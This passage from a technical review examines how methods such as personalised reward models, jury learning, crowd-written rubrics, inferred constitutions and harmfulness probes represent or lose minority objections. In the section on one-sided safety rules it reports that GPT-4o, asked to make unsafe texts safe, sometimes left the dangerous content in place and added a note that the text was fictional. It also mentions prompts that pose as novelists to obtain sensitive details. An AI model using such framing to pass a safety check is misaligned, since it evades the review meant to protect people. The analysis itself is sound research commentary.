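The model could learn a feature for pity if enough of the original raters objected to pity. But the number of features is limited, and training favours those that improve the most predictions. A feature for a rare objection improves few. Barreto and colleagues write that their model can adapt to people whose preferences are missing from the training data. In their main experiments, however, every artificial rater judged texts by the same 13 properties, such as length or number of adverbs. The 500 new raters had new combinations of likes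 and dislikes for these properties, so none had a new kind of objection. The model correctly predicted about 70% of their choices after ten examples from each rater.

Two other findings matter for anyone collecting judgments. Fitting personal weights to the features of an ordinary reward model gave no improvement, so the developer needs to know who made each choice while the features are still being learned. It is also better to recruit more people than to ask each person more questions. If m people each make n comparisons, the gap between a model's error on the training data and its true error is, with high probability, at most roughly

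√(2g(A/n + B)/m),

where A measures how much the error varies within one person's comparisons, B measures how much it varies between people, and g depends on the required certainty. Asking more questions shrinks only the part with A. If A and B are equal, 1,000 people with one comparison each give a limit less than half as large as 100 people with ten each. But one comparison reveals very little about a person's own weights, so in practice a developer needs several from each.

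Results with real people are discouraging so far. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each person's weights into a part shared by the whole population and a personal deviation. Their method recovered the known preferences of simulated people. They then tested it on 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset of real comparisons, where each person had typically made about 225. Deleting every personal deviation changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On PRISM, a person's own weights predicted their choices no better than another person's did.

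Eldagla and colleagues also tested LoRe, a closely related method that Bose and colleagues published in 2025, and got lower accuracy than its paper reports. Correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated that a data-preparation bug had affected the published figures. LoRe also doesn't allow negative weights, so with only one feature it can't represent two people with opposite tastes.

These results don't show that everyone in the two datasets wanted the same thing. Eldagla and colleagues used fixed embeddings from an ordinary reward model, and their artificial preferences were directions within those embeddings. If the embeddings don't represent pity, for example, the method can't find the people who care about it. Barreto and colleagues' failure with an ordinary reward model's features fits this explanation. Real people's preferences may also have been too weak or inconsistent to detect.

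Other recent work tries to learn a new person's weights from less data. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), on image generation, also adds a personal deviation to shared weights, and penalises large deviations so that people with few ratings stay near the average. This usually improves predictions, but a member of the mocked group who hasn't yet rated a mocking joke starts with weights that mostly reflect other people's tastes. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns good starting weights, and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) estimates a new person's weights in a single step. Both fit each new person's weights to the same features, so neither would capture the objection to S.

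### Traits, profiles and past ratings

Li and colleagues used PluriHarms, a set of 150 prompts rated by 100 people, to compare different kinds of information about a person. A language model rewrote each of 5,692 prompts in 11 versions, from harmless to clearly harmful, and a search algorithm picked the final 150, mostly borderline ones. The 100 people also answered questions about their background, morals, values and empathy.

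Features of the prompts, such as the type of harm and the values at stake, explained 27.3% of the variance in ratings. The raters' traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model also included combinations of traits. Raters with more exposure to toxicity online tended to give higher harm ratings, and raters with more education tended to give lower ones.

People differ more than the 2.3% suggests, because that figure covers only what the recorded traits predict. Two people of the same age, education and politics can disagree for years about what a chatbot should answer. The researchers also deliberately chose prompts that ranged from harmless to harmful, which increases the share of variance that prompts explain. Even so, a model using 119 numbers from a language model's embeddings of the prompts explained only 39.1% of the variance. The rest includes both lasting personal differences and inconsistency.

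Li and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, different information based on 100 prompts and asked it to predict ratings of the other 50. Errors are on a scale from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.1 equals ten points on the raters' 100-point scale.

| What GPT-4.1 received | Average error |
|---|---|
| No ratings | 0.263 |
| The average ratings of 100 prompts | 0.254 |
| A written profile of the person | 0.233 |
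| The person's own ratings of 100 prompts | 0.196 |

A person's own ratings were clearly the most useful, and a profile that GPT-4.1 wrote from them lost much of the benefit. Barreto and colleagues had found that two older language models did no better than chance after seeing ten choices. But those choices came from artificial raters whose preferences were about things like adverbs, and a language model's knowledge of human values does little to help it predict such preferences.

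The difference between 0.254 and 0.196 seems to measure the accuracy lost by averaging people's judgments, because both predictions appear to have been compared with individuals' ratings. If one had been compared with the average rating instead, the difference would also reflect the change of target, since an average is usually easier to predict. The table's column labels, "Individual" and "Aggregated", leave the targets unclear. But according to the table's note, the labels refer to the ratings used to fit the model, and the appendix describes calculating the error for each annotator and then averaging across annotators.

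The difference still doesn't cleanly measure how much accuracy is lost by averaging. The 0.254 comes from GPT-4.1's guesses at ratings after seeing other prompts' averages, so it includes GPT-4.1's own mistakes. Showing it those averages worked barely better than showing it no ratings. A cleaner test would use the raters' true average for each of the 50 prompts as the prediction for every person, but the paper doesn't report that error.

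Predicting the average rating also does badly on this measure because the median gives the smallest average error. If three people rate a prompt 0 and one rates it 100, predicting the mean of 25 gives an average error of 37.5 points, while predicting the median of 0 gives 25. Some of the gain from using a person's own ratings may come from learning whether they tend to give high or low numbers, which a simple correction for strictness could also capture.

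### From many predictions to one decision

Barreto and colleagues motivate their model with a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Any single answer would disappoint a large group, but a personalised chatbot could predict which answer each person prefers and give them that one. This works for matters of taste, but it doesn't help someone who objects to a chatbot telling anyone a joke that demeans their group, or a platform that needs one rule for everybody.

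In those cases the developer must turn the predictions into one decision. Suppose a model predicts how each of 100 annotators would rate the acceptability of three outputs on a scale from 0 to 100, and the developer blocks any output that scores below 50.

| Rule | Mocking joke: 70 people at 90, the 30 it mocks at 20 | Dull pun: everyone at 69 | Joke about a smaller group: 97 people at 90, its 3 members at 20 |
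|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 69 | 69 | 88 |
| Median | 90 | 69 | 90 |
| 20th percentile | 20 | 69 | 90 |
| Jury of 12 with 7 seats for the mocked group | 49 | 69 | too few members |
| Lowest score | 20 | 69 | 20 |

The mean gives the mocking joke and the dull pun the same score, even though the model predicted all 30 objections correctly. The median is even worse for the minority, since it would stay at 90 if those 30 people's scores fell to 0. Using the 20th percentile blocks the mocking joke but not the joke about the smaller group, to which only three people object.

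Taking the lowest score protects everyone in the pool, but it can block many more outputs than any one group flags. Suppose 20 groups each flag 2% of outputs. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody flags a given output is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so the rule blocks about 33% of outputs. It would block only 2% if all 20 groups flagged the same outputs, and 40% if their objections never overlapped. For the rule to block 1% of outputs when groups are independent, each group could flag only about one output in 2,000.

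The same arithmetic applies to the model's mistakes. If it wrongly predicts an objection from each group 2% of the time, the rule will block a third of the outputs that nobody objects to. Requiring objections from at least two groups would reduce that to about 6%, but it would also let through a joke that demeans only one group.

In Gordon and colleagues' jury learning, a developer sets the weight of each group explicitly by filling 12 seats with specified traits, such as four women or two Black conservatives. The system draws annotators who fit, predicts each one's rating and averages the ratings. It repeats this with 100 different draws and reports the median of the averages. The median reduces the influence of an unusual draw, but each jury still averages its members, so a minority needs enough seats to change the result. With six seats for the mocked group, the joke in the table would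 score 55 and pass; with seven, it would score 49 and fail. The system can also search for the smallest change of seats that would reverse a verdict, which here is a single seat.

### Who chooses the jury

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators, mostly from the chat service Discord, to choose juries for an imaginary platform. They analysed only 16 of the juries because two moderators had misunderstood the option "Other". Compared with the annotators who labelled the original data, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Many moderators said they had given more seats to groups that the sample comments attacked.

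On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from those of an ordinary classifier. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time on the comments whose verdicts changed, compared with 37.2% on the others. The average error in predicting the individual ratings of people on these juries was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the ordinary classifier.

The lower error is good evidence that the model represented the chosen jurors better. The 13.6% is harder to interpret because both the mix of people and the model changed. Jury learning was also better at predicting the average rating of ten annotators who had judged a comment, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41. Some verdicts would therefore probably have changed even if the jury had matched the original annotators. A fairer test of the moderators' choices would compare their juries with a jury of the original mix, using the same model for both.

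The moderators' power to choose is open to dispute. All 18 moderators were under 35, and 12 were White. A moderator could leave out a group by mistake or on purpose, or fill the jury with people who agree with them. Gordon and colleagues recommend that platforms publish the composition of their juries and let outsiders try different ones. They also warn that a company might use a jury to avoid responsibility for its policy.

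These models can represent only people who gave ratings. The jury-learning system doesn't allow seats for a group with too few annotators, so the researchers had to remove about 4% of the seats that moderators requested. When a group barely meets the minimum, giving it more seats makes the same few people represent everyone like them. For example, the test data contained only 54 Hispanic conservative men. PluriHarms has larger gaps, since its 100 raters all lived in the United States and all identified as men or women.

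Seats for groups also risk stereotyping. If a model gave all women the same predicted opinion, four seats for women would count one opinion four times. Gordon and colleagues avoid this by predicting individuals and showing how much members of a group disagree. Their results support this approach, since their model was much less accurate when given only people's groups. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) likewise cites research finding that gains from information about annotators often come from learning individual behaviour rather than demographic patterns.

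Jaggi and colleagues conclude that demographic details add little once a model has survey answers and past ratings. This held for three of the four language and embedding models they tried, where actual demographic details reduced the error by only 0.01. For the most accurate model, the error fell from 0.69 to 0.61, so demographics may still matter for that model.

Leaving out demographic questions doesn't fully protect annotators' privacy either. Jaggi and colleagues' model correctly predicted people's race 47% of the time and their gender 63% of the time from survey answers on topics such as social media use and experience of toxic content.

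## Summaries in words: rubrics and rules drawn from many people

If a developer compresses people's judgments into sentences, those people can read the result and dispute it. They can write the sentences themselves, or a language model can infer the sentences from the judgments. A model with a separate embedding for each annotator may correctly predict that an annotator will object to a joke, but the annotator can't read the embedding to check whether it reflects their reason.

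### Criteria written by a crowd

In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people from 19 countries about how its chatbots should behave. OpenAI reported in *Collective alignment* (2025) that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, a published statement of intended behaviour. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to find out why people prefer one answer to another.

Each participant saw up to 20 invented prompts, mostly on contentious subjects, and ranked four answers to each. They then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (an answer should avoid this) to 10 (an answer should do this), and could add their own. Nobody else saw the added criteria, so each has only its author's rating. After language models removed criteria that were unclear, contradictory or irrelevant, 986 prompts remained, with an average of 15.4 criteria each.

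An answer's score is the sum of the contributions from every criterion it meets, divided by the highest total any answer could achieve. Each contribution is

mean rating × n^(1/4),

where n is the number of people who rated the criterion. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so a criterion that 16 people rated counts only twice as much as one that a single person rated, if the mean ratings are equal.

This gives a lone objector a surprising amount of influence. Suppose three of 16 participants rate a ready-made criterion at 10 and the other 13 rate it at 0. The mean is about 1.9, and the criterion contributes 3.75 points. If one of the three had typed it in herself, it would contribute 10, almost three times as much, because nobody would have asked the other participants, who might have been indifferent or strongly opposed. Opposing ratings also cancel, so a criterion that eight people rate at 10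 and eight at −10 contributes nothing.

Often no answer can meet every criterion on the full list because some contradict each other, so the researchers also made a short list. A language model, with some human review, reworded every criterion as something to reward, merged those that overlapped, and chose up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings. When two groups want opposite things, the short list can include at most one group's request. About 95% of prompts have four criteria on their short list. An answer's score on the short list is the share of criteria it meets.

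One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny (one man having several wives) in rural Senegal. The table shows what happened to the main requests among the prompt's 13 criteria.

| What participants asked for | What the short list requires |
|---|---|
| A neutral, culturally respectful tone | The same |
| Verifiable economic advantages | The same, with citations |
| Simple analogies, such as comparing the family to a small business | The same |
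| An assessment of gender equality, including benefits and harms for women | A mention of how polygyny affects gender equality |
| Patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women | Nothing specific |
| Islamic context that explains the practice | Nothing |
| No moral or religious commentary unless the user asks | Nothing |
| The reasons for gender roles in rural Senegal | Nothing |

The two requests about religion contradict each other, and the short list leaves out both. The change to the criteria about women matters more, because an answer could now meet them by remarking that wives share the housework, without mentioning any harm. A participant who found such an answer unacceptable would no longer see her objection in the list. Analogies count for a quarter of the score, as much as gender equality.

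In another prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On the full list, participants on average opposed helping him, even within the law. Under the short list, the chatbot should warn him about legal risks, challenge the stereotype, point out the business advantages of women leaders, and not encourage men-only advertising, whether explicit or coded. A chatbot could meet every item on the short list and still explain some other lawful way to keep women out.

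### Why four criteria scored as well as fifteen

Hitzig and colleagues tested the lists on 982 people, of whom 685 had taken part in the original survey and 297 were new. The test used 140 of the prompts. For each prompt, participants ranked three answers: the crowd's favourite from the original survey, a rewrite of it based on the full list of criteria, and a rewrite aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity.

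With either list, individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The researchers also averaged everyone's rankings into a single order for each prompt. The full list's scores matched that order on 75% of pairs, and the short list's on 76%.

Discarding most of the criteria may have removed a minority's objection without any apparent loss, because the crowd's ranking is an average. If 13 of 16 people prefer an answer and three find it unacceptable, a list that omits the three people's reason may match the average ranking better than one that includes it.

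The answers were also too similar for a demanding test. All three came from the same favourite, so they probably rarely differed on the criteria that the short list had dropped. The two lists ordered about 90% of the 420 pairs (three for each of 140 prompts) the same way, so the comparison between the lists depends on the remaining 42 or so. The difference between 75% and 76% is about four pairs.

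The four answers in the original survey varied more, because a language model had written them to represent different points of view. For these answers, the full list matched the crowd's order on 61% of pairs and the short list on 58%. This is only weak evidence that the dropped criteria mattered, because the people who ranked the answers had also supplied the criteria, which may have favoured the full list.

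Written criteria have an advantage over a reward model because people can challenge them one at a time. One prompt came from a parent who wanted to talk to their child about the family's beliefs on being gay. OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking met all four criteria on the short list, and GPT-5-Chat met two. One that GPT-5-Chat missed was encouraging the parent to express unconditional love. Someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't urge this can delete the criterion and recount, and GPT-5-Thinking still wins by three to two.

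### Principles inferred from choices

Most preference data don't include people's reasons, so a language model has to guess them. In constitutional AI, a language model judges outputs by a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this method by starting with people's choices and searching for a short constitution that lets a language model reproduce as many of those choices as possible.

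First, a language model proposes principles that would explain each choice, such as preferring the more polite output. The method groups similar principles using embeddings and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to every comparison. By default, the method discards any principle that is relevant to fewer than 10% of comparisons. It ranks the rest by the number of choices they predict correctly minus the number they predict incorrectly, and keeps the best few, usually five.

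This procedure favours broad principles over precise ones. In data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, the principle of choosing the overly long answer was relevant to 97.1% of comparisons and right on 57.1% of those. Its net gain, correct choices minus wrong ones, is about 14 per 100 comparisons. A principle that was relevant to 12% of comparisons and right every time would gain 12, so it would rank lower. A rule against telling blind users to touch hot pans would almost certainly fall below the 10% cutoff for relevance in any general dataset, even if every annotator supported it.

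The main test used AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers that four people had compared. Findeis and colleagues took the majority label for each pair, which removed the dissenters' choices at the start. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, predicted these labels about as well without a constitution as with one, because its preferences were already similar to the labels. To test whether a constitution could add information that GPT-4o lacked, the researchers reversed every label. With a constitution drawn from 65 reversed comparisons, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs, compared with 27% without one. With 324 comparisons, it matched 61% with a constitution and 34% without.

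The constitutions clearly carried some information, but simply reversing GPT-4o's usual choices would have matched about 73% of the labels in the first test and 66% in the second. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few principles that contradict the model's usual choices may be enough to make it reverse them in general, even on comparisons the principles don't cover. Much of the improvement may therefore come from conveying that the labels were reversed. The researchers also caution that quite different constitutions can reproduce the same choices equally well, so a principle that works isn't necessarily the one people used.

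More recent methods build rubrics for reward models in a similar way. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) derives criteria from individual comparisons and then selects a compact set that covers them. *OpenRubrics* (2025) and *CDRRM* (2026) keep a rubric only if a language model applying it chooses the same answer as the recorded human label. This check helps remove bad guesses, but if the label records the majority's choice, it also rejects a rubric that perfectly expresses the dissenters' reason, because that rubric favours the other answer.

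Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, find how answers differ before looking for reasons why people prefer one. They subtract one answer's embedding from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each difference with a few features, here about four from a set of 32. A language model then describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how the feature affects people's choices, controlling for answer length.

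Across seven datasets, these features predicted choices with an average ROC AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. The researchers calculated that the features kept 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and 84% of what the original embeddings could achieve. Part of one dataset included annotators' explanations of their choices, which the method hadn't used. A language model judged that at least one active feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. The features therefore reflect some, but not all, of the reasons people gave.

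One feature showed that Chatbot Arena's users strongly disliked refusals, a preference that Inverse Constitutional AI had missed. An answer that refused was 31 percentage points less likely to win, and users often chose an unsafe answer instead. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where this feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. This raised accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. The researchers could make this correction because they could read the feature and disagree with it, but a developer could use the same technique to delete inconvenient objections.

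Like the other summaries, a list of average effects can hide a minority's preferences. In the Community Alignment data, people generally preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues used the annotator IDs to estimate that 18% of annotators preferred the opposite. Even with IDs, no method can recover an objection to something unless the answers people compared differed in it. For example, if both answers in every pair express pity for disabled users, or neither does, people's choices contain no information about whether they object to pity.

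### A written profile of each person

A developer can write a description of each annotator instead of summarising the whole crowd. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave a language model some of a person's ratings and had it write a short profile of the values that might explain them. A second model, trained for the task, used the profile to predict the person's other ratings.

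They measured how much useful information the profile kept. If L is the average penalty for wrong predictions, the share is

(L with no information − L with the profile) / (L with no information − L with the person's own ratings).

When Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the profiles, the share was above 70% on all four large datasets. Profiles were also more useful than demographic details on every dataset that included them, except a survey of political opinions. But the 70% is a share of what the second model could learn from the ratings, not of everything the person values. GPT-4.1's profiles of the PluriHarms raters kept only about 45% of the ratings' benefit, measured by average error. Sorensen and colleagues trained the model that read the profiles, which may explain part of the difference.

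They also tried assigning people to a few shared profiles. On the DICES safety ratings, two profiles kept 60% of the information. One described a high tolerance for offensive language and a narrow definition of toxicity, and the other described a strong reaction to negativity and potential harm. These profiles mostly describe how strict people are. With four profiles, a more specific view appeared, that context and intent matter. The groups were spread almost evenly across demographics, so sorting the raters by age or race would not have revealed them. Shared profiles worked less well on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings, perhaps because people's objections there were more varied.

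A profile is still a guess about someone's values, and the same ratings may fit several guesses. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people correct their own profiles. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested a version of this in *From Weights to Words*. A language model proposed ten dimensions that might matter in moral dilemmas, such as privacy and respect for tradition, and the researchers found a direction in an embedding space for each. After every choice, some participants saw what the model had inferred about them and could confirm or remove each inference.

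In the experiment with 450 people, restricting the model to the ten named dimensions made it 8.1 percentage points more accurate on new choices than restricting it to ten random directions. Letting people confirm or remove inferences added another 4.5 points. When 449 other people chose between films, the same kind of feedback didn't improve accuracy, yet participants clearly preferred the summaries that included it. A person's approval of a description is therefore poor evidence that the description predicts what they will choose. Approval may still matter, since people may want a say in how a company describes them.

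### Rules for what is unsafe

The annotator policy models that Oesterling and colleagues use to infer people's rules from their verdicts produce something closer to a written policy. GPT-4o first listed the safety-related words and phrases in BeaverTails, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. After merging similar entries, the researchers had 483 concepts, such as "weaponry" and "evasion techniques". An embedding model marks about ten of them as present in each text. An algorithm then looks for a small set of rules that reproduces one annotator's labels, in the form

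unsafe if (A) or (B and C) or (D and E and F).

For example, the rules for GPT-4o's own labels flagged any text about weaponry, and any text that combined "substances" with "drug consumption methods".

Oesterling and colleagues report that such rules were 71% to 91% accurate on new examples from two datasets. The 91% is for BeaverTails' original human labels, and the highest figure for the five language models that served as annotators was 83%. Accuracy also overstates how well the rules work, because they caught only 47% to 78% of the outputs that these models had labeled unsafe. In a more controlled check, the researchers instructed one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules correctly reflected the difference.

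Oesterling and colleagues then studied human annotators, using the 350 DICES conversations and a new list of concepts that also described what the user and the chatbot were doing. They compared each annotator's rules with rules fitted to experts' labels and found that some annotators had misread the task and judged the user instead of the reply. Unlike the experts, other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The researchers blame the policy, which didn't say whether changing the subject was enough, but these annotators might have objected even under a clearer policy.

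Rules fitted to the majority verdict within a demographic group could also differ from rules fitted to the overall majority verdict. Millennials had a rule, which the older group lacked, against conversations that combined a false claim, a kind tone and a change of subject. It applied to a conversation in which the user said the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot responded warmly about the wonders of nature and asked about Mount Everest. Most groups had rules that flagged conversations the overall majority had accepted.

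These rules state objections that a majority label would have erased, and a policy team could discuss them. But a rule with three conditions may describe only one or two of the 350 conversations, and the researchers counted its successes on the same conversations that produced it. The researchers suggest adding the groups' rules that are missing from the majority's set. Each added rule can only block more outputs, so the number blocked grows much as it does when a developer acts on any group's objection.

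### Can context make an output acceptable?

The form of these rules depends on a claim that safety is "one-sided". Oesterling and colleagues argue that people call a text unsafe because of something in it, such as offensive language, but don't call a text safe because it discusses food. Their models therefore treat every output as safe until a rule applies. If one set of concepts makes an output unsafe, adding more concepts can never make it safe.

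Many annotators would accept a slur quoted in a history lesson to explain how people used it, but reject the same slur used as an insult. If "offensive language" is enough to trigger a rule, the rule would flag both, even if the lesson also has the concept "educational purpose". The rules for GPT-4o's labels on the second dataset, WildGuardMix, failed even more clearly because they flagged any text with the concept "vaccination", which would include a plain answer about flu jabs.

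Refusals raise the same problem. In one BeaverTails exchange, a user makes a crude sexual request and the chatbot refuses, calling the request inappropriate and sexual. The language models disagreed about whether this reply was safe. The reply mentions sex, but it's acceptable because it is a refusal.

Oesterling and colleagues partly address this by giving each side of a distinction its own concept. "Model complies" can count as evidence of harm while "model refuses" doesn't. Similarly, a developer could replace "offensive language" with "offensive language used as an insult". One-sided rules like these can handle any exception that someone anticipates and the system can recognise. But deciding whether a slur is used as an insult takes judgment, and the researchers deliberately kept such interpretation out of their concepts so that differences between annotators would show up in the rules.

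Some outputs are unacceptable because of what they leave out. An answer about a medicine, for example, may be dangerous because it omits the maximum dose. Many of the criteria in CoVal are requests to include something, such as a warning to the manager about legal penalties. A one-sided rule can handle a missing warning only if "omits the warning" is on the list of concepts. So the claim holds for a suitable list of concepts, but it isn't a general fact about how people judge. The DICES raters whose shared profile described context and intent as important probably wouldn't accept the claim as describing their own views.

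Keeping rules one-sided has a good practical justification, though. When Oesterling and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make unsafe texts safe with small edits, it sometimes left the dangerous content alone and added a note that the text was fictional. A rule that allowed fiction to offset bomb-making instructions would reward this trick. One-sided rules don't, although the added words might change the text's embedding enough that the embedding model fails to mark a dangerous concept. Several of the disputed prompts in WildGuardMix use the same tactic, including one from a supposed novelist who wants details of the security around critical infrastructure. An exception for fiction would help people posing as novelists as well as real ones.

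## Whether harmfulness is a single direction in a model's embeddings

Some researchers have asked whether all kinds of violation, including weapons, scams and racial abuse, shift a language model's embeddings in the same direction. If so, a developer could collect judgments about a few kinds and use that direction to score the rest, whereas a written policy needs a separate rule for each.

### From labelled examples to a direction

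A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer produces a new embedding for every word. To train a linear probe, a developer chooses a layer, runs labelled examples through the model and records their embeddings, which typically contain several thousand numbers. The simplest method then subtracts one average from another:

w = average embedding of unacceptable examples − average embedding of acceptable examples.

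The result, w, is the direction. To score a new text with the embedding x, the developer multiplies each number in x by the matching number in w and adds up the products, which gives w·x. Another common method, logistic regression, adjusts w and a constant b until

1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

is close to 1 for the unacceptable examples and close to 0 for the acceptable ones.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for violence and one for mockery. A developer has 100 violent outputs at (1, 0), 100 mocking jokes at (0, 1) and 100 harmless outputs at (0, 0). Subtracting the harmless average from the violent average gives the direction (1, 0), and subtracting it from the mocking average gives (0, 1). Because these directions are perpendicular, a probe for violence gives every mocking joke a score of 0. If violence and mockery shared a direction, a probe for either would catch both. That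 would help a developer who had no examples of mockery, but the score wouldn't distinguish mockery from violence.

### The "moral direction"

An early claim of this kind concerned BERT, the older language model that Muhumuza and colleagues also used. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) put 54 verbs into questions such as "Should I lie?" and found the direction along which the embeddings varied most. This direction accounted for 25.64% of the variation, with verbs like "murder" at one end and "congratulate" at the other. The researchers called it the "moral direction" and used it to score longer phrases from −1 to 1. "Killing people" scored −1.0 and "killing time" 0.4.

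The scores correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 crowdworkers, which is impressive for a method that used no labels for individual verbs. But the researchers had picked the verbs to include clearly good and clearly bad actions, and many of the test actions from the same earlier list, which makes a high correlation easier to get. When they drew verbs at random, the main direction explained only about 15% of the variation, and its correlation with people's answers ranged from none to moderate. With another embedding model, they found no single clear direction even for the chosen verbs.

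### Fifty-five kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions* (July 2025), Shah, Angeline and colleagues looked for a common direction among 55 categories of harmful prompt, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta. For each category, they trained a probe to tell ten harmful prompts from ten harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. This gave them 55 directions in every layer.

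They then measured how many components they needed to describe the 55 directions. A method called singular value decomposition finds the line that holds as much as possible of the directions' total squared length, or "energy", then the best line perpendicular to it, and so on. If σ₁² is the energy in the first component, σ₂² the energy in the second, and so on, the effective rank K is the smallest m for which

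(σ₁² + … + σ_m²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ,

where τ is the share of the energy that the developer wants to keep. With τ at 0.95, K was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. A model from another company, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, showed the same pattern, but only at lower values of τ.

The probes were 90% accurate on held-out data from the same sources. Average accuracy fell to 65%, where guessing would give 50%, on a set of 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a standard safety test, and 100 school maths problems. In this second test, a prompt counted as harmful if any of the 55 probes classified it as harmful.

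The 90% figure may be too high. A tenth of 20 prompts is only two, and the probes were applied to the embedding of every word. If the researchers split the data by word instead of by prompt, they tested each probe on words from prompts it had also been trained on.

A bigger problem is that all 55 probes used the same ten harmless prompts. Suppose every embedding was random, with no difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Each direction would be the average of ten random embeddings minus the average of the ten harmless ones, which is the same for every probe. The first component would then hold about (1 + 55) / (2 × 55), or 51%, of the energy. With different harmless prompts for each category, it would hold only about 2%.

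Chance therefore doesn't explain 95%. Something must distinguish the harmful prompts in general from those ten, but it could be length, subject matter or phrasing rather than harm. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* gives an extreme example. Every prompt in AdvBench, a popular collection of harmful prompts, ends in a full stop, and almost none of the Alpaca prompts do. A classifier that used only the final punctuation mark separated the two almost perfectly, so the researcher removed the punctuation before training any probes.

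The highest-scoring words suggest that Shah and colleagues' probes had learned something besides harm. Nine of the top ten words for the weapons probe in one layer were also in the top ten for the data-theft probe in another. They included "the", "spokesman" and "Halifax". Other probes gave high scores to a weather report about the "threat" of thunderstorms and to a club's "confidential" recipe.

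### What an effective rank of one leaves out

Even if the common direction is harm, an effective rank of one doesn't mean that the 55 directions are the same. For example, each direction could be the sum of a shared part of length 5 and an individual part of length 1, perpendicular to the shared part and to the other 54 individual parts. Each direction would then have a squared length of 25 + 1 = 26, so the total energy would be 55 × 26 = 1,430. The first component would hold 55 × 25 + 1 = 1,376 of this, or 96%. The effective rank at 95% would therefore be 1, although the differences between 55 distinct categories would remain in the other 4%.

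If the developer subtracts the average direction before measuring, only those differences remain, spread equally over 54 components, and the effective rank at 95% rises from 1 to 52. Both numbers are correct, but the first mostly measures the size of the shared part.

A small part of a direction can also have a large effect on a score, because the score depends on the text's embedding too. Suppose one of the 55 directions is for pity, and its probe gives the shared part a weight of 5 and the pity part a weight of 1. The chatbot's advice to touch the hot pan measures 2 along the shared part and 0 along the pity part, so it scores 5 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 10. A reply that pities a disabled user measures 0 and 10, so it also scores 10. If a developer keeps only the shared part, the first reply still scores 10 but the second scores 0.

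Shah and colleagues tested whether one direction was enough for each category. They removed the part of every embedding that lay along the category's direction, then trained a new probe on what was left. Average accuracy fell only from 90% to 87%, so the first direction didn't contain everything that distinguished the harmful prompts. The new probes could equally have found another aspect of harm or another difference between the harmful prompts and the same ten instructions.

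*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports a similar test with a very different result. Its directions came from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, without final punctuation, and the test included prompts from other collections. After the directions were removed, new probes averaged a ROC AUC of 0.60 with one way of reading the embeddings and 0.78 with another, where 0.5 is guessing. In these four small models, a single direction held most of the usable information, at least for a given way of reading the embeddings.

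The two ways of reading the same layer gave different directions. One took the highest value of each number across all the words in the prompt, and the other used only the final position. The directions were about 73° apart, though each separated harmful from harmless prompts well even on embeddings read the other way. Unrelated directions in spaces this large are almost always within a few degrees of 90°, so these two were related, but neither was the only direction for harm.

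There is also some direct evidence that different categories of harm have partly distinct directions. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) found that when the shared part is removed from a category's direction, the remainder still affects how harmful a model judges a prompt to be and whether it refuses. *HarmThoughts* (2026) compared four pairs of harmful behaviours in the reasoning that four models write before they answer, and the behaviours appeared to have distinct directions in every model.

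In Shah and colleagues' data, however, the parts of the directions specific to each category don't follow any obvious pattern. When the researchers grouped the 55 directions by similarity, the groups matched the dataset's broader categories no better than chance. The model may organise harm differently from the people who made the dataset, or ten prompts per category may be too few to separate what is specific to a category from noise.

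More data makes the overall direction stable. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) fitted a direction in each layer to different random portions of a larger dataset and got nearly identical results. They also found that categories of harm become detectable at different layers. Scores for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into helping with something harmful, typically rose from about the seventh layer, while scores for social stereotypes rose less steadily from about the nineteenth. A developer who picks a layer where jailbreaks are easy to detect could miss stereotypes. Rastogi and colleagues found that stereotypes were also the category on which experts and more diverse annotators disagreed most.

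### Meaning or wording

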